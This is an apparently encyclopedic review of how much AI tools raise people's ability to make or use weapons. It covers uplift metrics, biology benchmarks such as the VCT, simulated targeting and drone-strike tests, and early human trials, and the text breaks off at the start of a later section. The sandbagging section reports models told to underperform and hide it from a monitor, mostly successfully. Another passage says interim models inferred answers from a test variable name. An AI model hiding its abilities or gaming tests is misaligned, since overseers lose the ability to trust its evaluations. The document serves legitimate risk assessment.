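# How readily existing AI tools could be misused for weapons and violence: the technical evidence

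## What an assessment of weapons misuse measures

Chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems can explain laboratory methods, write software and propose new molecules. These abilities are useful in medicine and industry, but they might also help someone trying to build a weapon or attack people. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers therefore test how much existing systems would help such a person. Much of their published work deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Other weapons, such as firearms, explosives, missiles and armed drones, are classed as conventional.

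Asking a model for something dangerous and seeing whether it answers is a poor test, because much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a joint work of more than a hundred independent experts, points out that in biology some of the abilities that could help with a weapon also help medical research. An alarming answer may also repeat what anyone could find online. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should ask whether the model increases the harm its users are able to do. That question is much harder to answer and concerns the users as much as the model.

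### The chain from intent to harm

For an attack to succeed, someone has to want to carry it out, plan it, get the materials, produce the weapon and use it, and the weapon then has to hurt people. A threat model describes who might do this, with what weapon, by what steps, and where AI could help.

Some invented numbers show why each step from intent to attack matters. Suppose that someone who already has the intent has a 50% chance of arriving at a workable plan, then a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of producing the weapon and a 20% chance of using it successfully, where each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of completing every step is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same multiplication as it tries to set common danger limits for AI companies.

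A tool that helps only with planning can at best raise the planning figure from 50% to 100%. That doubles the overall success rate to 0.2%, so 998 people in 1,000 still fail. A tool that raised the production figure from 10% to 40% would quadruple the overall rate. We can therefore learn rather little from a model's score on planning questions until we know where people currently get stuck.

Many people who try to make CBRN weapons probably get stuck on the physical steps. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hold novices back. There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on these obstacles. First, if a person can complete a step by several routes, the chance of completing it is higher than the chance for any one route, so an estimate based on a single route is too low. Second, help can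 arrive at several steps at once, and doubling the chance of success at two of them quadruples the overall chance. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites earlier mathematical work by Sandberg and Nelson in which making several steps easier amounts to reducing the number of steps. Third, Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation to turn some practical obstacles into informational ones, which is where AI helps most.

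### Who is helped, and by which tool

How much a tool helps can depend on who is using it. A novice, someone with little or no training in the field, may fail at almost every step, and so has the most room to improve. A trained specialist can already do some of the work and might mainly save time. A state programme has staff, money and laboratories, so basic instruction adds almost nothing, though help with a new design might be useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from an industry consortium, distinguishes "lowering barriers to entry", which lets more people in, from "raising the ceiling of harm", which lets capable actors do something worse. Whether AI mostly empowers novices or people with existing expertise is still in dispute.

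Developers are often vague about who they think might misuse their models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) reviews the safety policies of twelve developers. For CBRN, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", Anthropic's to people with, for example, undergraduate science degrees, and that of G42, an Emirati company, to someone with only introductory biology experience. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor at all. These differences matter because a science graduate may manage a procedure that someone who took one course can't. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets both a minimum and a maximum level of education for its non-expert. For biology, that person must have passed at least one relevant college-level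 course but not finished a degree in the subject, so the biology results don't describe someone with no college-level biology.

AI tools also differ in what they can do and in how much control the developer keeps over them. General chat models are large language models (LLMs) that can discuss nearly any subject, and agents are LLMs equipped to plan, operate software and carry out long tasks. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download. Users can remove the built-in refusals, and, as James Zhang stresses, nobody can recall the release. Anterola and colleagues represent this difference with a multiplier on expected harm, which is 1 for public access through the developer's service, lower for vetted access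 and potentially higher for open weights. Their values are guesses, but the ordering seems right.

Biological design tools learn from biological data to predict or design molecules or genomes. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that their users have traditionally been specialists, and that somebody still has to make and test the designs they produce. This category overlaps with the others, since most biological tools are open-weight and general agents have begun to operate them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could manage the initial interactions, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. There is little evidence on how much the design tools add to the danger, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes "a distinct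 lack of empirical data".

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful or related task with an AI tool than without it. The baseline is how well they do without the tool, usually with ordinary internet access. Suppose 10 people in 100 finish a task using only the internet, and 20 in 100 finish it when they also have the tool. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 2 as a ratio. If the figures were 1 in 100 and 2 in 100, the ratio would still be 2, but the difference would be only 1 percentage point.

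Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, which allows comparisons between tasks that researchers score differently. When nobody in the baseline group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such a result as a warning that the tool has given people an ability they lacked altogether, though in a small trial it might equally be luck. The ratio can show large uplift only if most people fail the task unaided. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which three of the five participants without AI completed a harmless laboratory task within two attempts. Even if everyone with AI had finished it, the ratio could not have gone above 1.67.

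The choice of baseline can determine the result of an assessment. OpenAI's policy compares its models with the tools available in 2021. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Other analysts assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what is already available, which can include other models. The same model might show a large uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over a rival that anyone can download today, and both findings would be correct.

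Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI institute ties it to real-world harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The person's starting point also matters. Gupta and colleagues measure help with writing an attack plan from scratch separately from help with improving an existing one.

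Knowing how to make a weapon is also different from being able to make one. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve the term "real uplift" for a gain in practical skill, which depends partly on tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by doing. A better written plan shows only a gain in knowledge. Researchers can't legally or ethically have volunteers make weapons, so they use harmless stand-in tasks. It is mostly unknown how well performance on these tasks predicts performance on the real ones.

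### From uplift to risk

Capability is what a model can do, or help someone do, when nothing restrains it. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks that limit what users can get from it. Risk is the harm to expect when real people, with their own intentions, use the model with those safeguards in place. The three are easily confused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for instance, describes an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 participants, run with the safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges) turned off. That is a sensible way to measure capability, but it doesn't show what an ordinary account holder would have got from the same models.

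For the step to risk, Anterola and colleagues use a short formula:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that 1,000 people try to carry out some attack in a given year, each with the 0.1% chance of success from the invented chain above. On average, one succeeds. Planning help that raised the 50% to 70% would multiply each person's chance by 1.4, bringing the average to 1.4 successes. The improvement in production from 10% to 40% would multiply it by 4, bringing the average to 4. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks when more or fewer people try.

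| People who try | No tool (0.1% each) | Chance × 1.4 (0.14% each) | Chance × 4 (0.4% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 5.6 | 16 |

The ratios are the same in every row, but the danger also depends on how many people try. If the attempts are independent, the stronger tool raises the probability of at least one success from about 1% to about 4% when 10 people try, and from 63% to 98% when 1,000 do. The expected number of successes depends as much on the number of attempts as on the chance that each succeeds. A tool that improved nobody's chances but tempted another 3,000 people to try would lead to four expected successes, the same as a tool that quadrupled the chances of the original 1,000. If fear of detection cut the attempts from 1,000 to 250, the fourfold tool would leave the expected number at one, where it started.

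Experiments have found multipliers of this size. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the study measured accuracy on biology tasks at a computer. Using 4.16 in the formula as the change in the chance of a successful attack would assume that every other link also improves or holds.

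*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how a hypothetical future AI, good at both laboratory coaching and attack planning, would change the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic. It estimates that such an AI would raise the number of people able to engineer a virus about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, partly because the additional people are not the most likely to attack. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates and laboratory training are about ten times as likely to try as science graduates, but the AI only doubles the biologists' success rate, while it raises the graduates' rate from 1% to 11%. These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range around the 1.0% runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the assumed share of people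 who try in a given year, well below one in a million, rests on judgement and sparse historical data because no laboratory trial can measure it.

Harm per success can also change separately from the number of attempts and the success rate, and a single uplift figure would hide such differences. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which considers how wars outside the great powers might contribute to catastrophic terrorism, rates each of the three factors. For the spread of AI capabilities, it rates an increase in the success rate as highly likely, in the number of attempts as unlikely, and in severity as a realistic possibility.

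The published evidence comes in several kinds, and they bear on different parts of the chain.

| Kind of evidence | Link it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets and simulations with a model alone | Knowledge for planning and production | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Trials of people planning at a desk | Planning | Materials and practical work |
| Trials in a working laboratory | Production, through harmless stand-in tasks | Intent, materials and use |
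| Tests of biology and chemistry design tools | Design, which feeds into production | Who could make what the tool designs |
| Developers' release decisions | None directly; a judgement across several links | How much the judgement rests on unpublished results |
| Misuse that companies find on their own systems | Intent and planning among real users | Users whom the company misses, and open-weight models |
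| Case reports of violence | The whole chain, one case at a time | What the attacker would have done without the tool |
| Expert forecasts | Number of attempts, chance of success and harm together | Whether the estimates are accurate |

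## Tests of models alone, by question sets and simulation

The simplest way to learn what a model could contribute to a weapon is to test it with no human user involved. Researchers write a fixed set of questions or tasks, called a benchmark, then run many models through it and compare the scores. The better benchmarks also have scores from human experts. This work has gone furthest in biology.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

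The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Its makers came from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, as Chow reported in *New Lab Partner* (2025), a *TIME* article.

According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was just under six years) to write the questions, and 68 of them wrote more than 500 based on their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. The questions concentrate on methods with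 dual-use potential, and SecureBio left out a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

A typical question sets out an experiment in which something has gone wrong, followed by four to ten statements about it. In the format SecureBio prefers, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Guessing earns very little, because there are 15 possible selections with four statements and 1,023 with ten.

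SecureBio gave 36 virologists questions in the areas where they said they were most competent, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had been given. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and ranked in the 81st percentile. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, so models had been ahead of the typical expert for more than a year before the comparison was published.

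The scoring rule accounts for much of the experts' low average of 22%. Suppose every question had six statements and a person judged each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right would be *p*⁶, so someone who is right about 78% of statements would score 22%, and someone who is right about 87% would score 44%. On these simplified assumptions, the experts misjudged about 22 statements in 100 and o3 about 13. That is a clear lead for o3, but calling it "twice as good as a virologist" would be misleading.

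Scores also depend on the answer key. A few virologists had to agree on each answer, so the test rewards agreement with expert consensus. SecureBio suspects that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected, while models have learned the views of hundreds of specialists from papers, forums and patents. It also noticed a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the key. Once models outscore the people who write the answers, it's hard to tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

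The OECD's incident monitor, in *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), treated the high score as a sign of a credible risk that non-experts would make deadly bioweapons. SecureBio wrote more cautiously that the test does not measure hazardousness itself, because it covers only standard techniques that laboratories use every day for beneficial research. It claimed that models can give troubleshooting advice that normally requires years of training, and that the same skill would apply to more worrying methods.

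A beginner may not know enough to ask questions as detailed as those in the VCT. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, which is where the test begins. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't account for how the questions are written. Each includes an accurate description of the experiment by a virologist who already knows what matters, while a novice may leave out the one detail that would explain the failure. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, whose novices used models on question sets of this kind, also note that most earlier biology benchmark studies gave the model a single query, which is far from how a person works through a problem.

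### Scores since 2025

Other biology tests have produced results similar to the VCT's. In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found that several matched or exceeded experts on other difficult benchmarks, including one on planning gene cloning. In the RAND study *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, Dev, Teague and colleagues (2025) also found that leading models scored near or above expert level on tests of biological knowledge.

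Scores have kept rising. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT and outperformed every expert who had taken it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done the same. The next OpenAI model reached about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own run and 57.8% in SecureBio's, the highest SecureBio had recorded.

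SecureBio has also built harder and more specific tests. One covers work with selected human pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. Another, World Class Biology, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the pathogen test and 53.2% on World Class Biology. SecureBio ranked it above all the human experts on both tests, except for one person who had answered only two of the World Class Biology questions. Comparisons with human experts can rest on little data, because experts often answer only part of a test.

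Newer models don't score higher on every test. Astra scored 61.6% on World Class Biology, against 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two scored about the same on the pathogen test.

Models still fall short of strong experts on some tests. OpenAI uses four sets of questions about laboratory problems to judge whether a model could give meaningful help to a novice, and it sets a threshold for each based on how experts performed. For three of the sets, the threshold is roughly the score that the top fifth of experts reach. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question counted as their joint answer.

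| Test | What it covers | Expert bar | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Errors in well-known published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Know-how that is obscure to outsiders | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

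ProtocolQA is the test on which models clearly trail experts. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience took it, and Astra scored well below the best of them even under generous scoring. Astra may still do better than a typical scientist, because the comparison is with scores near the top of the group.

Astra scores below the human baseline on ProtocolQA but above it on TroubleshootingBench, even though both ask for written answers about faulty procedures. If models got their scores mainly by remembering what they had read, one would expect the opposite, because the procedures in ProtocolQA are better known. A likelier explanation may be that the human baseline on TroubleshootingBench is low. The 12 experts who took it were working with other people's private versions of laboratory methods, which would be hard for anyone.

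OpenAI has a second group of tests for a higher level of danger, at which a model could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat. Four of them require the model to predict the results of biological experiments, mostly from unpublished data. Astra missed the threshold on all four. It scored 0.528 on one, practically the same as its predecessor's 0.529. OpenAI set these thresholds largely by internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside specialists, and calls them preliminary, so we can't tell from the results whether a human expert would have done better.

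### How refusals distort the scores

The table includes the last column because models refuse to answer some of the questions. Developers train them to refuse, but a refusal hides whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes most of the largest jumps in Astra's refusal-adjusted scores to this safety training.

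The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions. Astra's raw score of 63.3% corresponds to 38 correct answers, and its adjusted score of 90% to 54, which implies about 16 refusals or evasive replies. The raw score counts those replies as wrong, while the adjusted score follows OpenAI's method and counts them as correct. SecureBio's usual method leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The way refusals are counted therefore determines whether the model scores above or below the expert bar of 80%.

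None of these methods works well when refusals are common. On SecureBio's pathogen test, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest, but those questions may have been easier. SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then supplied part of the answer, so deciding what counts as a refusal takes judgement.

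Developers can avoid much of the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without the trained tendency to refuse. OpenAI did this for Astra's higher-level tests.

### When a benchmark stops being informative

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that the publicly described biology benchmarks had all saturated quickly, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skill. OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and its tacit knowledge test for this reason.

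The highest achievable score may be below 100%. Justen found that scores on several older benchmarks had levelled off well short of 100%, probably because some of the questions or answers were wrong. On the VCT, Astra still has plenty of room to improve, at under 60%, but no human expert has scored higher. Further gains would show that models are improving, but there would be no higher human score to help interpret those gains.

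In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which benchmark questions are still useful. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question doesn't help compare models if they all get it right or all get it wrong. They found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative. Among those that still separated models, recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. This is some reason for concern, although nobody has directly tested whether those tasks are linked to real risk.

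Scores can also be too high if the questions, or close copies of them, have leaked into a model's training data, because the model might then repeat an answer it couldn't work out. Test designers usually guard against this by keeping their questions secret. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, for example, never published their tacit knowledge questions. However, this prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

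Information can also leak within a test, which can easily make the test measure something its makers didn't intend. In one protein test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to identify the working designs in groups of five without being told how many worked. Some interim versions of Astra inferred from a variable name in the test software that only one design in each group worked. The final version still scored 0%, against 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

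*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse the right requests, argues that existing biosecurity benchmarks are often small or narrow, and that most don't separate knowledge that could lead to catastrophe from ordinary dual-use research. A model could gain ten points on such a benchmark by improving only on the less dangerous questions.

Outsiders often can't tell whether any of these problems affect a particular result. According to Epoch AI, developers reveal so little about most of their other biological tests that it is impossible to know exactly what they measure. Fear of giving away dangerous information might explain some of the silence, but Epoch AI doubts it explains all of it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports with STREAM, a standard for what such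 reports should contain. They chose these reports because they had some of the most detailed documentation available, so most others are presumably less informative.

### Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons and explosives

Published scores for other weapons are much scarcer than for biology. OpenAI has a single category for biological and chemical risk, but all the tests it lists under it for Astra are biological. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological threats because they could be more severe, and it uses the biological results as an indicator for the whole category. This priority may be sensible, but it leaves chemical risk almost unmeasured, since a model's skill at explaining why a virus culture failed is weak evidence of its skill in chemical synthesis. WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of potentially dangerous knowledge, includes chemistry questions, but answering multiple-choice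 questions is very different from practical work.

The public has even less evidence about nuclear and radiological weapons. The system card for Astra assigns danger levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but has no separate level for nuclear risks. Governments classify much of the relevant knowledge, so the people best qualified to write and mark the questions often can't publish them or even say how a model scored. Explosives have attracted far less published testing than viruses, even though they are far more common in actual attacks. With so little published testing, the lack of alarming scores isn't evidence that models can't help.

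### Simulated targeting and drone tests

Conventional weapons had a similar gap until recently. In September 2026 Anthropic published a set of tests in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*. Some measure how well a model can identify and locate people, and the others measure how well it can write flight software for a small simulated drone. Anthropic tested four of its own models (Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and open-weight models from China, chiefly Kimi K3.

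In the first targeting test, models had to work out which accounts on different social media platforms belonged to the same person, then sort the people into categories of interest. The 200 tasks used invented posts from fictional protest movements set in Mexico City and Kolkata. Mythos Preview did best on both parts. Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models at matching accounts when evidence was plentiful, but worse than them when it was sparse. Speed may matter more than accuracy here. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to process a typical case of 37,000 words, while a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read it. The invented posts were repetitive and somewhat unnatural, and Anthropic treats the scores only as a rough guide to how the models compare.

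The location tests used real data. In one, models estimated where 6,000 photographs had been taken, without search tools or attached location data. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, so half of its guesses were at least that close. There were no human scores for these photographs, so Anthropic used scores from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess locations from street-level images. The game's champion players, the top 0.01%, had a median error of 151 km. The comparison is rough, because the players saw different images and could look around the scene, whereas the models had one still picture. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the best models have become exceptionally good at locating photographs.

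A median error of 37 km is too large to locate a person, so the share of photographs placed within 1 km is a better measure of that ability. The open-weight model Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the photographs within 1 km, nearly as many as Opus 5's 18.0%, even though its median error of 385 km was about twice that of Opus 5.

In the other location test, models had to find the home area of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users from a week of their posts. Median errors were close together, ranging from 20 km for Mythos Preview to 31 km for Sonnet 5, with Kimi K3 at 26 km. At least one model placed 135 users within 1 km of home, though Anthropic attributes 23 of those mostly to luck.

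The posts had been public since 2010, so Anthropic checked for leakage by giving the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asking where they lived. No model did better than always guessing New York would have. The check is useful, but it wouldn't catch a model that had memorised the posts themselves and could recognise them.

In the drone tests, the model instead wrote software, tried it in a simulated flight and revised it using the results, for a fixed number of launches. In the strike test, the drone had to hit a vehicle that someone had already pointed out to it. This test had nine settings, from a brightly coloured parked car to camouflaged or evading vehicles, with 60 launches in each. In a second test, the drone had to drop a simulated payload within five metres of a target. The table gives the main scores, all from Anthropic.

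| Measure | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: median error | 37 km | 47 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 23.1% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Posts: median error | 20.1 km | 20.9 km | 21.7 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
| Strikes on a bright parked car | 70% | 53% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Strikes on a car at road speed | 20% | 17% | 47% | 0% | 1.6% |
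| Strikes over all 540 launches | 13% | 10% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Payload flights on target, stationary target | 92% | nearly all | nearly all | 92% | 83% |
| Payload flights on target, slow-moving target | 77% | 69% | 76% | under half | 53% |

Opus 5 was the best at strikes, hitting the target on 20% of 540 launches, or about 108 times. Nearly half of those hits came from the easiest setting, where it hit on 48 of 60 launches (80%). When the vehicle blended in with its surroundings, Opus 5 hit it 8% of the time and no other model hit it at all. In the hardest settings every model was near zero. Success in the payload test also fell as the settings got harder. Nearly all the models could easily drop the payload onto a stationary target, but in the hardest setting, with a weaving target and gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights, Mythos 5 on 7% and Mythos Preview on 4%.

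The third drone test required models to get a drone to a destination while the satellite navigation signal failed or gave false positions. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 reached the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 got about a third of its flights to within five metres of it. Kimi K3 ended more than 100 metres away in every setting with interference, and no model succeeded in the hardest setting.

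Small differences between the models in these tests are probably not meaningful. The 60 launches in each strike setting came from five attempts of 12 launches each. Within an attempt the model kept working on the same software, so one good early idea could produce a long run of hits. One or two attempts might account for the difference between Mythos Preview's 70% and Mythos 5's 53%. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is far too wide to be explained that way.

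The gap between the open-weight model, Kimi K3, and the leading models varies by task. Kimi K3 was close to the leaders at locating people from their posts and useful for dropping payloads, but poor at guiding a drone into a vehicle. Anthropic warns against treating the gap as a sign of safety, since open-weight models have tended to catch up.

These tests used no real hardware. Simulated cameras produce much simpler images than real ones, which makes the task easier in some respects, though Anthropic notes that camouflage may work better in simulation and that real drones can carry better cameras. It regards the scores as a floor because the models had no internet access and no human partner, whereas a motivated person would have both. That is reasonable for writing software, but a real drone running the same software might hit less often than the simulated one, and someone would still have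 to obtain the materials and build it. Anthropic also acknowledges that the tests can't show uplift, because they had no human participants. Its evidence that the threat is real comes from weapons projects that it found people pursuing with Claude, and it uses the simulations to track how fast the ability is growing.

### Models that underperform when tested

A model could look safer than it is on any of these tests if it deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. To find out whether it would notice sandbagging, OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on 400 questions from WMDP. The accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

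OpenAI then used a second AI system to check the models' written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor still caught nearly every case from GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11% of those from Astra. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice, which checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if a model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

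In this experiment the models underperformed because OpenAI had told them to, so the results are evidence that Astra could hide its abilities, but not that it did so in its biology tests. The possibility of sandbagging matters most when a developer relies on a low score, as OpenAI does when it treats Astra as below its highest level of biological danger. Sandbagging can't explain a high score, so this doubt doesn't apply to the results in which models beat the experts.

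## Controlled trials of people planning at a desk

Unlike tests of models alone, controlled trials measure how much people gain from using a model. Researchers set a task, let only some of the participants use a model, and compare the results. In the trials below, participants write attack plans, answer biology questions or write software at a desk, and nobody handles a pathogen or a dangerous chemical.

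In the standard design, researchers randomly assign participants to a control group with internet access or a treatment group with the internet plus the model. If the groups are large enough, random assignment evens out differences in skill between them. Experts then score the work blind, without knowing which group produced it, because a grader who expects the model to help might mark its users generously. Blinding is never perfect. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, who ran one of the 2026 trials, found that answers written with a model were longer and contained more step-by-step lists, so an alert grader could sometimes guess which group had written them. Participants always know which group they are in.

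### Two early trials with no clear effect

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND trial in which teams of three played a malicious group planning a biological attack. The main comparison had 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chat models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

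Four biology experts and four security experts scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), each judging only their own field. RAND does not mention blind judging in its main text. It combined the scores from the two fields using a geometric mean (the square root of their product), which gives a lower result when the scores are uneven. A plan scoring 3 in both fields gets 3, while one scoring 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

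Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, and no plan reached the satisfactory range of the scale. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.22 points about 64% of the time. RAND estimated that its trial could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a 0.22-point difference would have taken ten times as many teams. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect from those models but weak evidence against a modest one.

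Refusals probably held the scores down. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to ordinary search. The other refused less often, but its users lost time checking its answers. RAND did not test a model without safeguards, so the trial can't show what the same models would have contributed without refusals.

Differences between the teams also seem to have mattered more than the models did. RAND added three teams to one scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and they came last and third from last among the 15. The third, whose members were skilled with LLMs but had no background in biology or operations, got the highest score. Judging from its chat logs, it seems to have succeeded by reading the academic literature carefully. Its score is somewhat inflated, though, because it finished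 late and missed the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot. The baseline also comes from only four internet-only teams, one of which spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, so a single odd team can shift it.

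OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people working alone: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4. Everyone did five research tasks covering different stages of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant would work out every step for any one weapon. Blinded experts scored the answers out of 10.

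The biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points with the model, and the students' rose by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. Neither group became faster or more inventive. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", and none of the differences was statistically significant.

That last statement depends on a statistical correction. When researchers make many comparisons, a few will look significant by luck, so they set a stricter standard for each one. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 50 comparisons each would have to pass at 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant had it been the only comparison, and Walsh reports that this was critics' main objection. The correction is normal practice in science, where the main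 worry is a false alarm, but OpenAI itself notes that in a safety test a missed danger may be much worse. The most sensible reading is probably that GPT-4 gave the biologists a small real gain.

The trial can't show that experts benefit more than students, because the difference between the groups might reflect either their training or just the version of GPT-4 they used. The biologists had a special version that did not refuse requests, while the students had the ordinary one and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'.

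The scoring also has problems. Anyone who missed an early step got no accuracy points for the later ones, which makes some sense because a real project would fail at that step too. But as Walsh points out, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. The gain in completeness may also be overstated, because models write long answers, while people using a search engine don't always write down everything they find.

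### Larger gains with newer models

An early Anthropic experiment, conducted in 2024 with 30 experts and the Claude 3 model, also found no significant uplift, according to Gupta and colleagues' survey of previous trials.

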